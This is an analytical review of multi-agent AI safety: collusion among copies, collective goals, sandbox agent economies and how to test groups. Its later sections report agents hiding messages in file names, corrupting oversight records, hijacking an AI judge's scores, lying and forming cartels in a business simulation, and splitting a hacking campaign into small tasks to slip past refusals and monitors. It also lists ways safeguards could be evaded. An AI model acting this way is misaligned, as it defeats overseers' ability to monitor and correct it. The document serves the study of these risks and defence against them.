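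Suppose people need 5% of the world's resources, and an AI that took this share would lose 3% by losing human help and 4% in the conflict. The AI does better to respect their property, because it would lose 7% to gain 5%. Once it no longer needs human help, it would lose only 4%, so its self-interest no longer protects people. Laws that still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage would avoid this result.

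Davidson already accepts that misalignment is dangerous, and an AI that doesn't care about people is misaligned, so this argument doesn't refute his. But it shows why misalignment would be worse in an economy that no longer needs people. The rest of the disagreement depends largely on whom AI systems are aligned with. If they serve individual people, Davidson reasonably expects those people to notice the danger and act, but if they mainly serve institutions, the people at the top may have less control than he assumes.

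Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that the scenario has society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenario includes feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise, vote for restrictions or provoke serious conflict long before AI can replace them. This is plausible and makes a smooth decline less likely, but opposition would have to come early, because a strike has little effect once machines can do the work.

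### How far corporations are a guide

Corporations can already pursue goals that few of their members care about. A company can keep the same strategy after every employee who chose it has left. Even a chief executive has limited power to change its direction, because one who puts safety or fairness ahead of profit may lose the job to someone who doesn't. This can happen without anyone being malicious, and whether or not we regard a company as a group agent.

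The comparison with corporations is too reassuring in one respect. Every corporation so far has depended on people who need clean air and safe food, and who can refuse to do what it asks. Even governments that treat their citizens badly usually need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Corporations have caused serious harm even with these restraints, and we can't infer from their record how they would behave without them.

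Corporations are also hard to copy. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best companies haven't copied themselves and taken over every market because their people can't be copied, so a company can't reliably pass on what made it successful. An AI firm could copy its entire staff and start a new branch the same day. Competition would then favour whatever helps such firms grow, and would do so much faster than among human companies.

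The comparison may be too pessimistic in other respects. Managers and employees often put their own pay, promotion or comfort ahead of the company's aims, and AI agents may have no equivalent interests. Unlike an employer hiring people, an owner can also test an agent in thousands of simulated situations before giving it a job, then run exact copies of the version that did best. These tests would have to include the agent's place in the organisation, because Sol passed when tested alone but its mixed teams did not.

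## Aligning the group as well as its members

An owner who tests one agent thoroughly and then runs a thousand copies of it is assuming that a group of safe agents is safe. Some safety properties carry over from members to groups, but others need separate protection.

A ban on an action carries over from the members to the group if a single member would have to perform the action and every member obeys the ban no matter what it reads. If no agent will ever issue a payment without the user's approval, a group of such agents won't either. But such reliable obedience is hard to guarantee, because an agent in a group receives messages that nobody sent it during testing. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. The proof uses two numbered families of agents that can send each other numbers. Each agent is safe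 on every input when it works alone, but a pair with one agent from each family is unsafe exactly when their positions in the families match. If each family had 1,000 agents, 1,000 of the million possible pairs would be unsafe. Tests on single agents would find none of these pairs, and tests on random pairs would find about one per thousand tests.

Limits on what each agent can do don't carry over to the group either. Suppose one agent can read customers' records and another can send messages outside the company. Together they can leak the records, though neither can alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this problem can arise with only three capabilities, when one requires both of the others. If every capability required at most one other, a group could reach only what some member could already reach alone.

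*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. Each model did the parts that the other couldn't or wouldn't do. When the task was to generate vulnerable code, the individual models succeeded less than 3% of the time and the pair succeeded 43%.

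People also need to be able to stop or correct a group. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can form a group that doesn't accept it. For example, an agent might stop when its operator tells it to, but a coordinator that notices the unfinished work might assign that work to another copy of the agent. The job would then continue even though every agent would obey an order to stop. The operator therefore needs a way to stop the whole job, including the parts that agents have delegated to others.

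### Bounded services or a new agent?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought that people could have superintelligent abilities without creating a superintelligent agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. A translation service may need extensive knowledge of history, sport and chemistry, but it only translates text. Some services would develop new services at people's request, so the collection could eventually cover every kind of task.

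Drexler argued that a system of rational agents need not behave like one agent with a goal of its own, contrary to a common assumption. Rationality in the economist's sense requires only that an agent's choices fit some consistent set of preferences. An agent that does nothing or acts only once meets this requirement. There is also no standard way to combine several agents' preferences into one set. Rational agents can settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

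People can also use services to check each other, by asking one for a plan and another to find faults in it. Treating the two as a single agent would ignore this option. Drexler added that competition favours narrow services, because it costs money to provide abilities that a task doesn't need.

Hammond and colleagues are more worried about what services might do in combination. Separate systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals could together design dangerous compounds. A group could also acquire a goal that none of its members has. Moderation bots on a social network might gradually shift users' political views, although each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts. Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to a group if that helps to predict its behaviour, a less demanding test than the causal one used by Jørgensen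 and colleagues. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise argues that interactions among simple agents can produce a system with much more agency than any of them, though this does not happen automatically.

These positions are compatible, since Drexler denies that capable services must become an agent and Hammond and colleagues say that they could. Drexler also warned that linked services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour. They disagree about which conditions will hold in practice. Drexler assumes that designers can control what each service knows and remembers, and which other services it deals with. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that adapt to one another, often in networks that nobody designed as a whole.

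Drexler also listed conditions that make it easier or harder for AI systems to collude against the people using them. The last column of the table applies his list to a typical team of copies.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | A team of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents | Can be very large |
| Plans that survive a few refusals | Plans that one refusal can stop | Depends on whether members have a veto |
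| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Same training, often the same aim |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden | Long projects with shared messages and files |
| Common knowledge of these facts | Little knowledge of one another | May know that the others are copies |

Copies often have the riskier properties in this table. An operator could still follow Drexler's advice by clearing agents' memories between tasks, restricting their messages and using different models as critics. But companies now build many services on a few general models, and they give agents memory and ways to communicate because this makes them more useful.

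In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent. A group of OpenAI agents came closer in 2026, when they used file names in a software store as a hidden message board and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Anderson reports that they shared methods of attack, which probably helped some agents succeed where they would have failed alone. But the group's goal remained modest, which was to get the answers to the cybersecurity tests its members were taking. The incident is therefore good evidence that groups can gain dangerous capabilities, but weak evidence that they acquire new goals. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so ordinary agents might have behaved better.

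### A market with rules for agents

Drexler has since argued that good outcomes depend on the institutions that direct AI, according to Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026). In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose such institutions in some detail. They suggest that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that delegate tasks to one another. People might not notice its arrival, because no single agent would pass a test for it.

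One proposed solution is to have agents trade services inside a controlled market, which *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a sandbox economy. The paper distinguishes markets that people design from ones that emerge on their own. An agent economy that emerges with fully open boundaries isn't really a sandbox, so people have to build the controls deliberately.

The market's rules are the first of four layers of protection. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and regulation from outside. The table describes some of the main measures.

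| Measure | How it should work | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled boundary | Agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels, and people approve important actions | Any useful channel can leak, and agents can send more requests than people can check |
| Safety certificates | Customers pay more for certified agents | Uncertified agents are cheaper and faster, so customers may prefer them |
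| Tamper-proof log | Each entry carries a code based on earlier entries, so later changes are visible | Agents find ways to communicate outside the log |
| Circuit breakers | Activity slows or stops when it passes a danger threshold | Agents stay just below the threshold |
| Contracts with AI judges | Agents get paid only if a judge finds that they met the terms | Agents manipulate the judge |
| Collusion detection | Software looks for suspicious patterns of trade | Agents coordinate just by watching prices |
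| Central directory | Every agent has a permanent identity linked to a legal owner | Whoever captures the directory can disable the safeguards |

Tomašev and colleagues also propose charging agents for the harm they do to others. If an agent fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate, so it would pay a high fee, while an agent that adds new, verifiable information would pay little. But repetition can be valuable, for instance when a second agent independently confirms a finding, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that such a fee wouldn't suit every case.

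For risky jobs, an agent would have to deposit a bond and lose it if an independent AI overseer found serious misconduct. If cheating earns G and the overseer catches it with probability p, a bond of S makes cheating unprofitable when

pS > G.

If cheating earns $10,000 and the overseer catches 20% of cases, the bond must exceed $50,000 to deter it. If the overseer is a copy of the cheating agent and catches only 2%, the bond must exceed $500,000. The money belongs to the agent's owner, so the threat of losing it gives the owner a reason to choose a better agent but may not influence the agent itself.

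No single measure has to be perfect, because each layer can catch what another misses. Tomašev and colleagues note that this works only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four layers misses 10% of dangerous events. If they fail independently, all four miss one event in 10,000. But if they share a weakness that lets 5% of events through, all four miss at least 500 times as many. Layers that all rely on the same AI model could easily share such a weakness.

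Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than thoughts. This advantage depends on the agents using channels that regulators can see, and the hidden message board shows that they may not. OpenAI once cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents set it up again.

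Agents could also learn to avoid triggering alarms. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep the thresholds secret and change them, as financial auditors do. Many of the measures don't exist yet, and the proposal includes no experiments, so nobody knows how well they would work together. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat the choice of institutions for such markets as an open question for economists.

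### Can human institutions govern copies?

People already have ways to govern groups whose members they can't fully trust, but most of these rely on differences between members, which copies of one model may lack.

Reputation helps strangers trade. A buyer on an online marketplace can't inspect a seller, but a seller with hundreds of good reviews has a lot to lose by cheating. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that they can build similar records, though an agent could also earn a reputation for carrying out threats. Blocking a dishonest copy of a model achieves little if its owner can start another with a clean record, so the record needs to follow the model and the owner. One copy's misconduct is then evidence about all the others, so a bad record is more informative than a person's would be. A good record is less reassuring, because an unfamiliar situation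 could make every copy misbehave at once.

Agents must not control their own records. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which examines the incidents with OpenAI's agents, reports that the agents tried to make identities verifiable where they could, but also tried to corrupt records that others would use to check on them. Even perfect records can't prevent all misconduct, since an agent can know all the facts, verify every partner and still do something it knows is forbidden.

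To settle disputes between people who don't trust each other, courts need an impartial judge and penalties that matter to the loser. An AI judging a copy of itself may recognise a one-off mistake, but it is a poor judge of faults they share and might be vulnerable to tricks the accused knows. *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an AI in the judicial branch could check the risk assessments of AIs in the executive branch. If both branches used the same model, this check would be less independent than it looked.

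Hammond and colleagues tested whether an AI would try to manipulate an AI judge. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model, on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models, then told it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When it believed another AI would score the reviews, it tried to hijack the score in 4% of cases, and it got a score of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried this when it believed people would score them. The judge was a larger model from the same family. Newer models may be both harder to fool as judges and better at fooling judges as agents.

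A fine matters to an agent's owner, even if it means nothing to the agent. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the law already holds a company responsible as a single entity, and suggest similar rules for groups of agents. Insurers could then charge more for riskier agents or refuse to cover them. Hammond and colleagues note that if a developer and a user both took reasonable care, neither may be liable. When several parties are liable, courts can sometimes let the victim recover the full loss from any one of them. These rules work equally well for copies, as long as people or independent systems decide the cases.

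Peer review works among people because a reviewer knows different things from the author and is less attached to the work. A copy of the author knows the same things and tends to make similar mistakes. Routine approval by a second agent didn't prevent the ethical failures in Shen and colleagues' software teams. Drexler stressed that independent reviews, competing proposals and deliberate attempts to break a system all require contributors who really are independent. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families, which is still unusual. A copy can still be useful if the author's mistake came from missing information, such as a limit that the coordinator left out.

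Separating roles makes it harder for one person to commit fraud. If one employee approves payments and another makes them, a thief needs an accomplice. Separation also partly works for copies of an AI model, because software can enforce it. A copy without access to the bank account can't pay anyone, even if it agrees with the copy that wants the money. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent register a role and receive only the access that role requires. But copies may be willing to collude, so for important decisions the approver should be a person or a different model.

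Dividing the work can also hide its purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents carried out. This got past the agents' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors fail against such attacks when they examine each agent's work separately. A well-designed organisation therefore limits what each agent can do but has at least one monitor that can see the whole job.

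### How to test a group

Researchers don't yet seem to have compared these remedies in groups of copies of one model and in groups of different models. To do so, they would need tests that separate the effects of working in a group from those of using a better model or more computation.

They should therefore run the same model alone and in groups, with the same total budget. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure of capability that does this:

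collaboration gain = group's performance / best single agent's performance with the same budget.

Suppose one agent solves 40% of a set of problems and a team of eight solves 60%, which is 1.5 times as many. If one agent could solve 55% with the whole team's budget, for example by making repeated attempts, the collaboration gain is only 60/55, or about 1.09. Fan and colleagues count a gain above 1 as evidence of real collaboration if it holds up in repeated tests.

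Conduct needs a separate score, since a combined score could let higher profits hide worse behaviour. It also needs a suitable baseline, because a larger group has more chances to break a rule. Suppose each agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 16 agents breaks it is

1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 15%,

even if they never communicate. Researchers should therefore also test 16 agents that can't exchange messages. If agents that can communicate break the rule in 40% of runs, their interaction has made things worse. If the figure is 5%, they have restrained one another.

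Testing several group sizes matters because behaviour can change abruptly with size, as when preferences in the naming game reversed between groups of five and six. Ruling out rare failures takes more computation for large groups. If a group breaks no rules in n runs, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, or 300,000 agent sessions for a group of a thousand.

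Shen and colleagues (2026) came closest to this design. They tested several team sizes and scored business value and ethics separately, but giving single coders extra rounds doesn't guarantee equal computation. Xu and colleagues (2026) also measured completed work and forbidden actions separately in their office tasks. Kim and colleagues matched budgets but measured only performance. An experiment that combined Kim and colleagues' equal budgets with Shen and colleagues' two scores would show much more clearly how teamwork affects conduct.

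AI companies publish few such tests. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent evaluations in the system cards for new models are Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left this training out for Opus 4.8.

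In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) call for test environments where researchers can adjust the rules, the number of agents and how freely they can act. For example, researchers could vary how often the platform audits the agents and see whether misconduct changes. Such tests are difficult to design because very strict rules may suppress the behaviour researchers want to study, while a large and complex population makes it hard to tell what caused a result. A turn-taking rule might work for ten agents but fail when thousands try to use the channel at once.

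Tests by one company also can't show how its agents will behave with those of its competitors. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers may need to test their agents together, although companies may be reluctant to reveal commercial secrets. Government AI safety institutes could organise these joint tests.
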